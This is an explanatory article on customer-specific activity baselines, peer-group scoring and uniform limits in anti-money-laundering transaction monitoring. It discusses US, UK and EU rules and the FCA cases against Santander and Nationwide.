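# Customer-specific activity baselines and uniform limits in transaction monitoring

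## What transaction monitoring is and what the law means by expected activity

Transaction monitoring means checking customers' payments, by software or by hand, for signs of money laundering or other crime. Money laundering means disguising the origin of criminal money, often by passing it through accounts and businesses that look ordinary. Governments require banks to monitor transactions because banks see the payments. The European Union also requires it of notaries, lawyers and company service providers. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, divides ongoing monitoring into two parts, checking payments and keeping the information about each customer up to date.

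A bank can select payments for review by applying a uniform limit, which is one fixed amount, count or rate for every customer. Or it can keep a baseline, a record of what it expects a given customer to do, and review departures from it.

Suppose a bank flags incoming transfers above a uniform limit of $20,000. A hair salon that takes about $15,000 a month, nearly all of it by card from local people, receives $9,400 from a trading company abroad. The transfer is below the limit, so the bank doesn't flag it. An exporter of farm machinery at the same branch receives $60,000 from abroad every week, as it told the bank it would, and the bank flags it every time. Customer-specific baselines are attractive because they would flag the salon's unusual transfer and not the exporter's expected ones. Their weakness is that the salon's owner may have an innocent reason for the transfer, while the exporter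 may be laundering money through a business that behaves exactly as its owner said it would.

### One payment, from arrival to report

The bank's work on the salon's $9,400 begins before the money arrives, with customer due diligence, which means identifying a customer, learning the purpose of the account and keeping that knowledge up to date. In the United States, the bank uses this information to form a customer risk profile, its understanding of the money-laundering risk the customer poses. US banking regulators agree on common instructions for their examiners through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). According to a chapter of its manual, FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, the bank should understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, which may include the types of transactions the customer is likely to make, so that it can tell when a transaction is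 potentially suspicious.

When the transfer comes in, the salon will probably have the money before anyone examines it. Most payment providers monitor transactions after they happen, according to the *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) from the Electronic Money Association, the trade body for European electronic money and payment firms. Holding every payment for inspection would delay legitimate customers, and some risks show only in a pattern of several payments.

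The bank's software applies monitoring rules to the day's activity. Each rule has a threshold, the value at which it raises an alert. An alert sends activity to an investigator but is not a finding of wrongdoing. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, another chapter of the manual, describes both manual and automated systems. In manual systems, staff read daily or monthly printouts of transactions above some dollar figure, while automated systems apply many rules together. An automated system might test all retail customers against one set of criteria and those with direct deposits against a more refined set, or compare an account with its holder's profile. Some systems adapt as data accumulate, comparing a customer with the account's history or with a peer group, a set of similar customers whose activity serves as a standard. Alerts can also come from outside the software, as when a cashier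 notices something odd or a subpoena arrives.

An investigator now opens the salon's file, looks at the account's other payments and may ask the owner about the transfer. If the owner produces an invoice for second-hand chairs sold to a dealer abroad, the investigator closes the alert, which is how most alerts end. If the owner has no explanation, and three more transfers arrive from the same company and the money leaves within a day, the investigator passes the case to the person who decides whether to report it.

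A suspicious activity report is a confidential report from a bank to the authorities about activity it suspects. In the United States, banks send it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The bank may not tell the customer about the report. After filing, it has to keep watching the account and report again if the activity continues. Federal law shields the bank and its staff from civil liability for reporting, even if the report is voluntary and the sum is below the legal minimum, so a bank in doubt takes a greater risk by not filing than by filing.

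### Where US law brings in expectation

In the United States, the legal basis for customer baselines is a clause in the reporting rule. As FFIEC sets it out, the rule requires a bank to report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve laundering or other illegal activity, or that they were designed to evade the reporting laws. The bank must also report them if they have no apparent lawful purpose or are not of a type that "the particular customer would normally be expected to engage in", and it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts, including their background and possible purpose.

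The comparison is with the particular customer, so a $9,400 transfer from abroad can be unexpected even if other customers receive such transfers all the time. The type of transaction includes more than its size; the salon's transfer is odd mainly because of who sent it and from where. When a transaction is unexpected, the bank must look for an explanation, and it has a duty to report only if it finds none. The words "reason to suspect" also cover a bank that had all the relevant facts but never considered them together.

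The clause doesn't specify how far activity must depart from what is expected, or require the expectation to be recorded as a number. Some US reporting requirements don't depend on expected activity. Banks must report abuse by insiders in any amount, and file a separate report on cash transactions above $10,000 even when these are normal for the customer.

FinCEN's due diligence rule took effect in July 2016, and banks have had to comply since May 2018. A bank must learn enough about its customers to develop risk profiles, and must then monitor them to identify and report suspicious transactions. Under the due diligence chapter of the FFIEC manual, examiners expect the bank to use the profile to understand what a particular customer would normally do, "as a baseline against which suspicious transactions are identified". The manual is an instruction to examiners and not a regulation, but a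 bank that ignores it will have to defend that choice to the agencies that wrote it.

Not every US bank customer has an individual forecast on file. For lower-risk customers, FFIEC lets the bank draw its understanding from self-evident facts such as the type of customer, account or product, so a bank need not interview a student about a current account. This is in slight tension with the reporting rule's phrase "particular customer", but the two are compatible if the bank bases its first expectation on the category and the investigator looks at the individual once there is an alert.

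Examiners also judge the process more than the result. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that passes through it. It tells examiners not to criticise individual risk decisions where a bank has an effective process and has followed it, unless there was bad faith or damage to the programme as a whole. A bank is therefore unlikely to be in breach because it got one salon's baseline wrong, but it could be if it has no sound way of setting baselines.

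### The consistency test in the UK and the EU

British law adopted much the same standard in different words. The Money Laundering Regulations 2007 required banks to scrutinise transactions to ensure they were consistent with what the bank knew of the customer and the customer's business and risk profile. The regulations that replaced them in 2017 kept this test. It comes from EU directives, and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation repeats it almost unchanged in *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship* (2024).

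Under Article 26, a firm must monitor its customers throughout the relationship to ensure that their transactions are consistent with its "knowledge of the customer, the customer's business activity and risk profile". Where necessary, it must also compare the transactions with information about where the money came from and where it is going. Transactions that do not fit get a more thorough assessment. Article 26 sets no $5,000 minimum and does not mention what is normal. The standard of comparison is whatever the firm knows. This creates a temptation to learn little about a customer, because a firm that knows little will find little that conflicts with its knowledge.

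Other parts of the article limit that temptation. Firms must update customer information at least every year for higher-risk customers and every five years for everyone else, and must review it sooner when a customer's circumstances change or a relevant fact comes to light. The US approach is looser. According to FFIEC, events trigger updates, and banks have no blanket duty to refresh customer information continuously or on a schedule. Article 26 also ties the expectation to the customer rather than to a single account. Due diligence must cover every product the customer uses, and a firm in a group must take into account the customer's dealings with the group's other companies.

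### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Much of this law is under revision, and some of the texts that compliance staff discuss most are not yet binding.

| Text | Status | Effect on the duty to know what to expect of a customer |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule | In force | Contains the "normally be expected" test |
| US due diligence rule of 2016 | In force | Basis of the customer risk profile, which examiners treat as a baseline |
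| FinCEN proposal on anti-money-laundering programmes, April 2026, and matching Federal Reserve proposal, July 2026 | Proposals, not binding | None at present; the reporting test is in a separate regulation |
| Rewrite of the US due diligence rule | Not binding | Could change how banks build and refresh the profile |
| UK Money Laundering Regulations 2017 | In force | Contain the consistency test |
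| EU Regulation, Article 26 | Adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027 | Contains the consistency test and maximum intervals for updates |
| AMLA guidelines on ongoing monitoring | Final text published 2 December 2026 | Explain how to meet Article 26 |

In US law, the test of what a customer would normally do is in the reporting rule, and the customer risk profile is in the regulation on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. That regulation is the subject of FinCEN's April proposal and the Federal Reserve's July one. New programme rules could therefore change how a bank organises its due diligence and where it directs its effort without changing the reporting test. As long as that test stands, a US bank needs some idea of what each customer would normally do.

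The due diligence rewrite bears more directly on baselines. FinCEN had planned it for some time, and by late November *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot* (Díaz Santos, 2026) described it as already proposed. The article says due diligence is becoming continuous on both sides of the Atlantic. It may overstate the shift, since it appeared on the website of ThetaRay, a company that sells continuous monitoring software. If the article is right, the rewrite would change how often a bank revisits its expectations of a customer, but the bank would still need to have them.

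The main date in Europe is 10 July 2027, when a directly applicable regulation will replace directives that 27 member states had turned into differing national rules (International Banker, *One Rulebook, One Supervisor*, 2026). AMLA had until 10 July 2026 to issue guidelines on Article 26. It published a draft on 3 June, took comments until 3 September and released the final text on 2 December, nearly five months late.

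The draft went further than Article 26 by explicitly naming expected behaviour. Its paragraph 34(d) required a firm's monitoring framework to be able to identify transactions and activities "that materially deviate from expected behaviour". The Electronic Money Association objected to "materially" because AMLA had not defined it and national supervisors could interpret it very differently. It asked AMLA to describe the precise outcome it wanted instead. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation that campaigns on financial privacy, wanted the passage removed. It argued that identifying expected behaviour is unrealistic for the many firms that know very little about their customers because they deal with them only online or provide a narrow service.

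Privacy First's objection is reasonable for a small notary's office but much weaker for a bank that holds years of account records. AMLA had also made some allowance for this difference. The law firm CMS noted in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* that the draft let firms with little access to transaction data use alternatives, such as structured assessments of customer behaviour or reviews of documents. The complaint about "materially" is harder to dismiss, because if AMLA does not decide how large a departure counts as material, each firm will do so when it sets its thresholds.

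Deleting the phrase would not have freed firms from the duty, because the consistency test is in the Regulation itself. Firms should take AMLA's wording on expected behaviour from the December text, not the June draft, because AMLA rearranged the document in between. Paragraph 34 of the final version, for example, covers events that may trigger a customer review, such as a change of legal form or ownership (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*).

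The final guidelines leave firms free to choose their sources of information. AMLA considered requiring firms to consult specific registers but settled on general principles. A separate text, AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), covers what firms must collect during due diligence. AMLA finished its draft on 30 September, and adoption is up to the European Commission. Abbott Pugh quotes the December guidelines as saying that, where a firm has to verify a piece of information, "a customer's statement alone should not be considered sufficient". If a bank bases the salon's baseline on what the owner tells it to expect, it may still have to find something to support that answer.

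## Recording expected activity when an account is opened

When an account opens, the bank has no past payments to go by, so its first expectation of the account's activity has to come largely from the customer. A declared baseline is one taken from what the customer told the bank and the bank accepted.

### From answers to tests

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, fined Santander UK £107.8 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), a small business applying to the bank for an account had to state its trade, its expected turnover for the coming year, the deposits it expected each month, and whether it was a money service business, one that exchanges or transmits money for others. Staff then recorded the countries where the business, its people and its transactions were, and chose a four-digit code for the trade. A fuller questionnaire also covers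 the purpose of the account, the source of the opening funds, the share of cash, the main payers and payees, and the size and frequency of payments.

Suppose the owner of a new 30-seat café answers all of these questions. The café and the margins in the right-hand column are made up.

| Question | Owner's answer | Test for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the account | Running one café | Flag a month in which more than 10% of incoming money is neither card takings nor cash |
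| Trade | Café, no money transfer service | Flag more than two payments a month to money transfer firms |
| Source of opening funds | $40,000 of savings and $25,000 from a sister | Exempt these two senders from the other tests for 60 days, up to $65,000 in total |
| Expected turnover | $30,000 a month | Flag a month above $45,000 |
| Cash share | 25% | Flag a month above 40% |
| Countries | Home country, and Italy for coffee | Flag any foreign payment except payments to Italy of up to $2,500 a month |
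| Counterparties | Card processor, landlord, wholesaler, coffee roaster, four staff | Flag any new payee that gets more than $5,000 in a month |
| Size and frequency | Card takings daily, up to $1,500; one cash deposit a week, about $1,750 | Flag a single credit above $3,000, or more than eight cash deposits in a month |

The owner supplies the expected value, and the bank decides how far actual activity may differ from it. Together, the tests catch more than the turnover test would alone. A transfer like the salon's $9,400 from abroad would leave the café's monthly total under $45,000 but would fail the tests for purpose, country and size. A month with exactly $30,000 of takings, half in cash, would pass the turnover test but fail the cash share test.

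Before accepting the figures, the bank can check whether they are plausible. Takings of $30,000 over 26 trading days come to about $1,150 a day, or roughly 130 customers spending $9 each. Each seat would have to fill a little more than four times a day, which is believable if some customers take their coffee away. A lease or the till records of an earlier café would support the estimate. FFIEC also suggests cross-checking against information the bank already holds for other purposes, such as lending or fraud detection. If an owner forecast $18,000 a month on a loan application and $30,000 on the account form, the bank would need an explanation for the difference.

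### Individual profiles and category profiles

A bank with millions of customers can't hold this conversation with all of them. Where US examiners let it understand lower-risk customers by category, it can write one profile for the whole category. For student accounts, the bank might expect a few credits a month from family, an employer or a lender, and almost no cash. EU policy also makes allowance for low-risk customers. AMLA's *Minimum information to identify the purpose and intended nature* (2026), a February draft that AMLA has since superseded, required firms to understand at least how low-risk customers intended to use the product.

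Category profiles work well when the customers in a category resemble one another, as most student account holders do. A single profile for all cafés, however, would have to fit both a kiosk and a 200-seat restaurant, so it would be too loose to detect much unusual activity at the kiosk. The FFIEC expects a bank's method to distinguish significant variations in risk, and warns that these can exist within a single category. Individual profiles are worth the extra work where customers of one type differ widely or where the risk is high. Banks can later refine a category profile with peer-group norms, which they calculate from what similar customers actually do.

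Higher-risk customers have more to explain. FFIEC suggests that the bank consider asking about:

- the source of the customer's wealth as well as of its funds;
- the occupation or business of the people who own or control it;
- its financial statements, total sales and volume of cash transactions;
- where it is organised, where it mainly does business, and how far that is from the bank;
- its main trade area, and the expected volume of domestic and international transactions;
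- its major customers and suppliers.

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation (2024) also allows firms to seek more information about a higher-risk customer, its owners and the intended nature of the relationship. The bank can test payments directly against some of the answers. For example, if a company lists its major customers, the bank's software can flag large payments from anyone else. Other answers help the bank judge whether to believe the rest. A company that the FCA calls Customer A opened its account at a Santander branch about 40 miles from its office and its director's home, and the bank had no record that anyone asked why.

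### Who may change a profile, and when to review it

Once software tests payments against a profile, anyone who can edit the profile can prevent an alert. If the café's takings jump to $80,000 a month and its account manager raises the expected turnover to match, the turnover test raises no alert and no investigator reviews the account. FFIEC expects a bank's procedures to specify who may change a customer's risk profile, but leaves the choice to the bank. A bank would be sensible to keep this power away from staff who sell to the customer, and to record the old figure, the new one, the reason and the evidence. Staff can themselves be involved in misconduct. Santander concluded in 2014 that there had been misconduct in the opening of one of the accounts the FCA examined.

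Investigators need a way to add what they learn to the customer's profile. Customer A had described itself as a translation service. In March 2014 a Santander investigator found that it appeared to be moving money for others. Until February 2016, the bank had no established process for investigators to refer a customer for a new due diligence review. In February 2015, after two investigations, the bank's records still described the business as secretarial and translation work.

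FFIEC lists events that may call for a review of the relationship:

- a significant and unexplained change in account activity;
- a change of job, business operations or ownership;
- red flags from monitoring;
- a subpoena or other enquiry from law enforcement;
- bad press;
- the time since the last assessment.

According to CMS's summary, AMLA's June draft also included changes in the customer's identity, legal status, finances or status as a politically exposed person (broadly, someone in prominent public office). If a firm couldn't obtain updated information, the draft let it temporarily suspend or restrict transactions before ending the relationship. The Electronic Money Association complained that AMLA had not defined how long these temporary measures could last.

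A lasting gap between declared and actual activity is the most telling event for a baseline. The automated risk-rating system that Santander introduced in 2015 left this out. According to the FCA, the system rescored customers when they changed their details or asked for another product, but its triggers did not include changes in turnover or monitoring alerts.

### How declared figures go wrong

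A new business has to guess its future takings. The café's owner may never have run one before, so takings of $48,000 or $15,000 in the third month might mean only that the forecast was poor. An honest mistake usually appears early and affects only the total. The money still arrives as card takings and small cash deposits and goes to the same suppliers. The bank should treat the first figure as provisional, though a few months of matching activity don't prove it right. Customer A's account, for example, ran as expected for about five months before the large payments began.

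A dishonest customer can declare too much on purpose. If the café's owner claims $90,000 a month but takes in $30,000, a test set at one and a half times the declared figure won't raise an alert until the total passes $135,000. That leaves room for $105,000 of someone else's money. An account that stays far below its estimate month after month is a sign of this, but software that looks only for excess will never flag it. A second test, for activity below half the declared figure for six months, would catch it. The bank might also catch the overstatement when the account is opened, since $90,000 a month implies nearly 400 customers a day in a 30-seat café.

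At Santander, the declared figures were too low. The FCA examined six customers that the bank later identified as money service businesses and gave comparable figures for five of them.

| Customer and declared trade | Declared activity | Actual activity | Actual as a multiple of declared | First automated alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, translation | £5,000 a month | Over £1.5 million in November 2013 | Over 300 | After six months |
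| B, translation | £15,000 a month | £145,000 in October 2013 | About 10 | None in four and a half years |
| D, software publishing | £250,000 a year | Over £4 million in 2014 | Over 16 | After more than two years |
| E, management for holding companies | £250,000 a year | £4.9 million in 2013 | About 20 | None in three years |
| F, cargo handling | £45,000 a year | £428,000 over four years | About 2.4 | None in four years |

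The regulator picked out these cases as failures, so a designer can't use the multiples to judge how far an ordinary customer's estimate tends to miss. Fowler Oldfield, the gold dealer in the NatWest case, also deposited far more than the turnover it had declared. A low estimate carried little risk for Santander's customers, because the bank's software never compared it with their payments. It may even have helped them, because Santander gave businesses with a forecast turnover above £250,000 a relationship manager but did not expect branch staff to oversee the activity of smaller ones. Customers D and E both declared exactly £250,000, which may be a coincidence, but a forecast that is right at a product's limit is worth checking.

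Some forms let the customer tick a range instead of giving a figure. If the range is $100,000 to $500,000 a year and the software tests against the upper end, a business at the lower end can grow fivefold without triggering an alert. This problem shows up as many customers with identical baselines and very few alerts from the smaller ones.

Picking a trade from a list causes similar problems. In 2017 Santander reviewed the trade codes of 51,600 business customers and found that 38% did not match those at Companies House, the public register of UK companies. Santander's code list differed from the register's, so some mismatches may be clerical. The codes still mattered because Santander did not instruct staff to verify the trade of a business whose code carried a standard risk rating. Customer A's file held the register's code for financial intermediation and a web address containing "FX",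 a common abbreviation for foreign exchange. Staff nevertheless entered the code for translation, which the bank rated standard risk.

Accurate answers about expected activity are of little use if they never reach the monitoring software. The FCA found that expected turnover, occupation and nature of business should have fed into Santander's system but did not. Investigators looked up the declared turnover by hand when reviewing alerts raised by other rules.

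The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) on Nationwide, a member-owned lender with about 18 million customers, describes a similar gap. In July 2019 Nationwide began requesting more information from new customers and from existing ones who wanted another product. It collected this from 888,618 people in a year, about 5% of its customers, and stored it in a database that some investigators could use but the monitoring software could not. One customer under investigation for investment fraud had declared an income of £37,500 a year. Two payments of £40,000 and one of £50,000 into the account, each more than a year's declared income, raised no alerts. Nationwide then considered a rule comparing income with account turnover, but consultants warned in 2020 that the income data were not reaching the system and might be inaccurate. A firm can test for this fault by multiplying the declared turnover on a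 test account by ten and checking whether the alerts change.

### Personal accounts used for business at Nationwide

A declared baseline also fails when customers use the account for a purpose they did not declare. This was a large part of the case against Nationwide, which the FCA fined £44,078,500 on 11 December 2025 for weak controls between October 2016 and July 2021. Some customers ran businesses through their personal current accounts, although Nationwide's terms prohibited this and it offered no business current accounts.

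Nationwide asked customers about their income, occupation and lifestyle, but not about the nature of a business or its expected pattern of trade. It therefore could not tell normal business payments from unusual ones. The FCA identified a risk that business activity would come to look normal on a personal account, or that it would generate false alerts. Nationwide had evidence of false alerts from a risk assessment in February 2018, which found that business users accounted for 10% of all its alerts and internal reports of suspicion. The false alerts were taking up the time of a team already at full capacity. Nationwide judged some of the suspicions strong enough to pass on, and sent about 2,147 reports on business users to the National Crime Agency.

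In October 2016 Nationwide's internal auditors reported that an estimated 2,762 personal accounts received between 40 and 2,700 credits a month, against an average of four. A category profile for personal accounts, with a test on the number of credits, could have flagged all of these obvious cases of business use. It would have missed many others, because most business use was in accounts that customers also used for personal spending. An estimate in late 2019 put the number of business users at 17,000, and by July 2021 a model had flagged 133,200 customers who might need review. Nationwide eventually found that about 16,000 accounts were in business use and closed the vast majority.

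Nationwide had known for years that some customers were using personal accounts for business. In September 2017 managers decided to tolerate this for the time being, because Nationwide was planning its own business account and could move these customers there. They kept to that decision until around April 2020, when Nationwide dropped the plan. By then the government was paying furlough money to employers to keep staff on during the pandemic. Only employers could claim it, so a furlough payment into a personal account was a strong sign of business use. Nationwide's personal accounts received £64.6 million of furlough money, spread across 5,191 accounts.

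A Nationwide customer with a basic account had declared a job and an income of £80,000. No salary ever arrived, which was itself a departure from the baseline, since a baseline includes payments that should appear as well as ones that should not. The only outside credit before the furlough payments was for £40.86. The account then received £1.35 million of furlough money over 13 months and another £26.01 million over eight days in 2021, all from fraudulent claims. Nationwide had a rule for payments above £1 million, but it did not cover the payment system used for these payments. Its other rules ran monthly, so the alerts came at the start of the next month, when steps to freeze the accounts had already begun. The tax authority seized about £26.5 million, and about £820,000 was never recovered.

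A better baseline might have triggered an alert sooner, but Nationwide already had three internal reports of suspicion about this customer before the largest payments arrived. It alerted the authorities after the second report, in January 2021, and left the account open.

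## Grouping customers and comparing each with its peers

A customer's forecast may be wrong, and a new account has no history to correct it. But if the bank holds accounts for 200 other small cafés, it knows roughly how much cash a small café deposits, whatever the owner of a new one wrote on the form. Fraud detection compares activity with an expected value, and *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) says that value can come from the account's own past or from similar accounts. To use similar accounts, the bank first has to decide which accounts count as similar.

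### Grouping by attributes and by behaviour

The simpler way is to group customers by what the bank already knows about them, such as trade, size, product and region. The bank can place a café in its group on the day the account opens, and an investigator can see at once why it is there. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, mention applying the same idea outside banking, by grouping employees by job description to find staff fraud, and health care providers by speciality and location. But each added attribute makes the groups smaller. A bank with 2,000 cafés that splits them into four sizes, ten regions and three products has 120 groups with an average of 17 members, and some will be nearly empty.

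The other way is clustering, in which software groups customers by their account activity. A popular algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of group centres. It assigns every customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

A bank can group customers by both their attributes and their transaction behaviour. Three consultants, Herhold, Overton and Hale (2017), did this in *Optimizing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring Systems Using SAS® Analytical Tools*, using 10 million transactions by 150,000 customers. They first dropped balance enquiries and fees, which reveal little about laundering, and then separated commercial from personal customers. Next they put the remaining transaction types on a common scale so that large wire transfers would not outweigh everything else. They then used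 k-means clustering to sort the personal customers into five groups. One group had relatively high cash deposits and low outgoing wire transfers, while another had less cash and larger wire transfers. Grouping by the attribute "personal customer" alone would have hidden this difference.

Clusters are harder to explain than groupings by trade, and knowing that a customer belongs to group 4 doesn't help an investigator much. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes a study in which researchers sorted about 2.4 million clients of a financial institution into seven clusters. They then looked for simple rules that would reproduce the clusters, presumably because bank staff find rules easier to work with.

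### Judging a grouping

The members of a group should resemble one another. Weston and colleagues measured this for each account by averaging the squared difference between its figure and each peer's, first over the peers and then over time. A smaller result means the peers follow the account more closely. A bank can compare the result with the one it gets from randomly chosen peers, and if the two are about the same, the grouping is no better than random.

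A group also needs enough members that no single customer can shift the standard much. Weston and colleagues used 100 peers for each account. If a bank has only a dozen customers in a trade, it can merge neighbouring regions or size bands, though the members will then be less similar. A group can also be too large. In the consultants' five-group solution, one cluster held a large portion of the customers, and they concluded that a different number of groups might work better.

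The groups should be reasonably stable too. A bank can test this by repeating the clustering on data from another quarter and counting the customers who change groups. If many do, their alerts will change even though their behaviour has not. Some movement is legitimate, because businesses grow and change.

None of these checks shows that a grouping helps catch launderers. The bank would need known laundering cases to test that, and it has few. Jensen and Iosifidis found that studies using methods like these often contain little evaluation of performance.

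### Peer group analysis

Attribute groups and clusters place each customer in one shared group, whereas peer group analysis, which Bolton and Hand proposed for fraud detection in 2001, gives each account its own group. The software summarises every account's activity by week. It ranks the other accounts by how closely their past weekly figures matched those of the target account, and keeps the closest ones, for example the top 100. It then compares the target's activity each week with that group's activity in the same week.

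If a cardholder's spending doubles in December and their peers' spending doubles too, the software doesn't flag the account. If the cardholder's spending doubles in March while their peers' spending stays flat, the software flags it. A test based on the account's own history would treat both increases the same way unless it adjusted for Christmas.

Weston and colleagues tried the method on four months of real card data. They chose about 4,000 accounts that had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. In the fourth month, 6% of the accounts had fraud. Every midnight, the software summarised each account's last seven days by the average amount spent, the number of transactions and how widely spending was spread across merchant types. It then measured how far the account was from its peers on all three measures together.

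To test whether the method does more than find accounts that are unusual for the bank as a whole, the researchers ran it again with every other account as a peer. They concluded that some accounts follow one another closely enough to reveal fraud, and that the method finds frauds that do not stand out in the whole population. They also warned that it will not work for every account, because busy accounts need busy peers and an account with an erratic pattern may have no good peers.

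Card fraud is easier to detect than laundering. A thief's spending usually breaks with the cardholder's pattern, and the fraud comes to light fairly soon. A launderer may control the account from the first day, and Bolton and Hand note that it can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme. They still thought banks could apply peer group analysis to laundering. The method seems best suited to an account whose activity changes, such as one held by an honest firm that criminals take over.

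### A robust peer score

A simpler calculation works with any kind of peer group:

peer score = (customer's figure − peer median) ÷ median absolute deviation

The median is the middle value when the figures are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle values if there is an even number of figures. To get the median absolute deviation, the bank takes each member's distance from the median, ignoring whether it is above or below, and finds the median of those distances. The result shows how far a typical member is from the group's median. Here are made-up figures for eight small cafés.

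| Café | Cash deposits in a month | Distance from median ($7,500) | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,500 | $2,000 | −2.0 |
| B | $6,300 | $1,200 | −1.2 |
| C | $6,900 | $600 | −0.6 |
| D | $7,300 | $200 | −0.2 |
| E | $7,700 | $200 | 0.2 |
| F | $8,300 | $800 | 0.8 |
| G | $9,000 | $1,500 | 1.5 |
| H | $24,000 | $16,500 | 16.5 |

In order, the distances are 200, 200, 600, 800, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000 and 16,500. The middle two are 800 and 1,200, so the median absolute deviation is $1,000. Café H is 16.5 times as far from the median as a typical member, and no other café scores above 2 or below -2.

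Statisticians call the score robust because one extreme member hardly affects it. If café H had deposited $240,000, the median and the median absolute deviation would be the same. The more familiar method uses the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread that gives extra weight to large distances from the mean. Café H pulls the mean up to $9,375 and the standard deviation up to about $6,000, so it is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A common cut-off is three standard deviations, which no member of a group of eight can reach, however much cash it deposits, because its own figure inflates the standard deviation.

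The robust score is undefined when more than half the members of a group have the same figure, because the median absolute deviation is then zero. This is common. Most student accounts, for example, receive no cash. The bank therefore has to set a minimum spread, which determines how high the first student to deposit $500 scores.

The result also depends on which figure the bank compares. If café H has 100 seats and takes in $96,000 a month, its cash deposits are a quarter of its takings, which may be normal for the trade. A bank can avoid many alerts caused only by a business's size if it scores cash as a share of takings as well as the cash amount.

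### Starting a new account

After a month or two, an account has a little history, but not enough to trust. The bank can blend the account's own mean with the mean of its peers and move the weight towards the account's own figures as they accumulate:

weight on own mean = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of months of history, and k is a constant the bank chooses. The peers' mean gets the rest of the weight. For example, k might be 6 for an account that averages $4,000 a month and whose peers average $1,200.

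| Months of history | Weight on own mean | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 0.25 | $1,900 |
| 6 | 0.50 | $2,600 |
| 18 | 0.75 | $3,300 |

After two months, for example, the baseline is a quarter of $4,000 plus three quarters of $1,200. The constant k is the number of months of history at which the two means count equally. Insurers use the same formula to price policies for customers with short claims records. They set k higher when one customer's months vary a lot, because a short history is then a poor guide to that customer's average, and lower when customers differ a lot from one another, because the group's average is then a poor guide to any one of them. If a customer's months typically differ from that customer's own average by $2,450, and customers' averages typically differ from the group's by $1,000, k is the square of 2,450/1,000, or about 6.

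Blending keeps the bank from judging a new customer on one odd month. It also lets the customer's own behaviour gradually determine the baseline, so if the $4,000 a month is criminal money, the bank comes to expect most of it within 18 months.

### The check-cashing business that deposits cash

The FFIEC warns that monitoring an account only against its own history can mislead if the activity doesn't fit that type of account. Its example is a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash. Such a business gives people cash for their checks, minus a fee, so it normally deposits checks and withdraws cash.

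Suppose the business has deposited about $80,000 a month for three years. A test against its own history raises no alert because the deposits have been steady. But its peers withdraw a median of $150,000 a month, with a median absolute deviation of $30,000. The business is $230,000 from that median, which gives it a score of 7.7. The explanation may be innocent, such as a busy grocery shop under the same roof, but the bank still needs to obtain it, because three years of steady deposits don't explain why the business differs from its peers.

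The FFIEC concludes that the profiles and rules in a monitoring system should reflect what is reasonable and expected for each type of account. The bank therefore has to keep using the peer score after an account has built up a long history. If it compares accounts with their peers only while they are new, the check-cashing business will escape detection as soon as its own figures dominate the baseline.

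### When the group is wrong

Peers are a poor standard if the group is too broad. Suppose the bank puts the eight cafés in one group with eight restaurants that deposit between $18,000 and $40,000 a month:

- the restaurants deposit $18,000, $20,000, $23,000, $26,000, $29,000, $32,000, $36,000 and $40,000;
- the median for all 16 businesses rises to $19,000;
- the median absolute deviation rises to $11,000.

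Café H now scores less than 0.5. Its deposits have not changed, but they are ordinary for a group that includes restaurants.

If a bank gives a customer the wrong trade code, it compares the customer with the wrong businesses. Santander's Customer A was coded as a translation business but moved money for others. Its £1.5 million in a month would have stood out among translators, so a peer score could have exposed the error. But a code for a trade that handles a lot of cash makes large deposits look normal. NatWest also had the wrong code for the gold dealer Fowler Oldfield. A bank can look for such errors by grouping customers both by trade code and by payments. If a firm's code puts it with translators but its payments put it with money transmitters, the bank should check what the firm does.

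Moving a customer to another peer group can suppress an alert, just as raising the customer's expected turnover can. FFIEC says that changes to monitoring systems should generally require approval from the compliance officer or senior management, and a bank would be wise to require the same approval for changing a customer's peer group.

The group may also contain offenders, and a robust score works only while most of the group is honest. If three of the eight cafés deposit between $23,000 and $26,000, café H still scores about 10. If a fourth deposits $22,000, the median rises to $14,650, the median absolute deviation rises to $8,350, and café H's score falls to 1.1.

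Weston and colleagues dealt with contamination by excluding suspect peers. Each day, they stopped counting an account as a peer for others if it had strayed far from its own peers, and they kept only the 75% of each group's members closest to their own peers. This works against scattered frauds but does little against a gang that opens 20 similar businesses and runs the same scheme through all of them, because none of the 20 strays from the others. Clustering on behaviour makes this worse by putting the gang's accounts together. A partial answer is to treat some whole groups as suspicious. In the study of 2.4 million clients, the researchers marked two of the seven clusters as risky, one for many small transactions and the other for larger transactions in older accounts.

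### Lawful customers who differ from their peers

A peer score measures how unusual a customer is, and many people are unusual for lawful reasons. A migrant may send money to parents abroad every month, a charity may collect half its income in a few weeks, and an actor may earn nothing until a large fee arrives. If 90 of 100 personal customers send nothing abroad, the median amount sent and the median absolute deviation are both zero. The minimum spread chosen by the bank then sets the scale for the other ten customers' scores, and these customers may trigger alerts every month for the same reason.

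This can happen even if the software does not use nationality or religion. Lawyers call it indirect discrimination when a rule looks neutral but disadvantages a particular group in practice. Dutch law permits it if the rule serves a legitimate aim.

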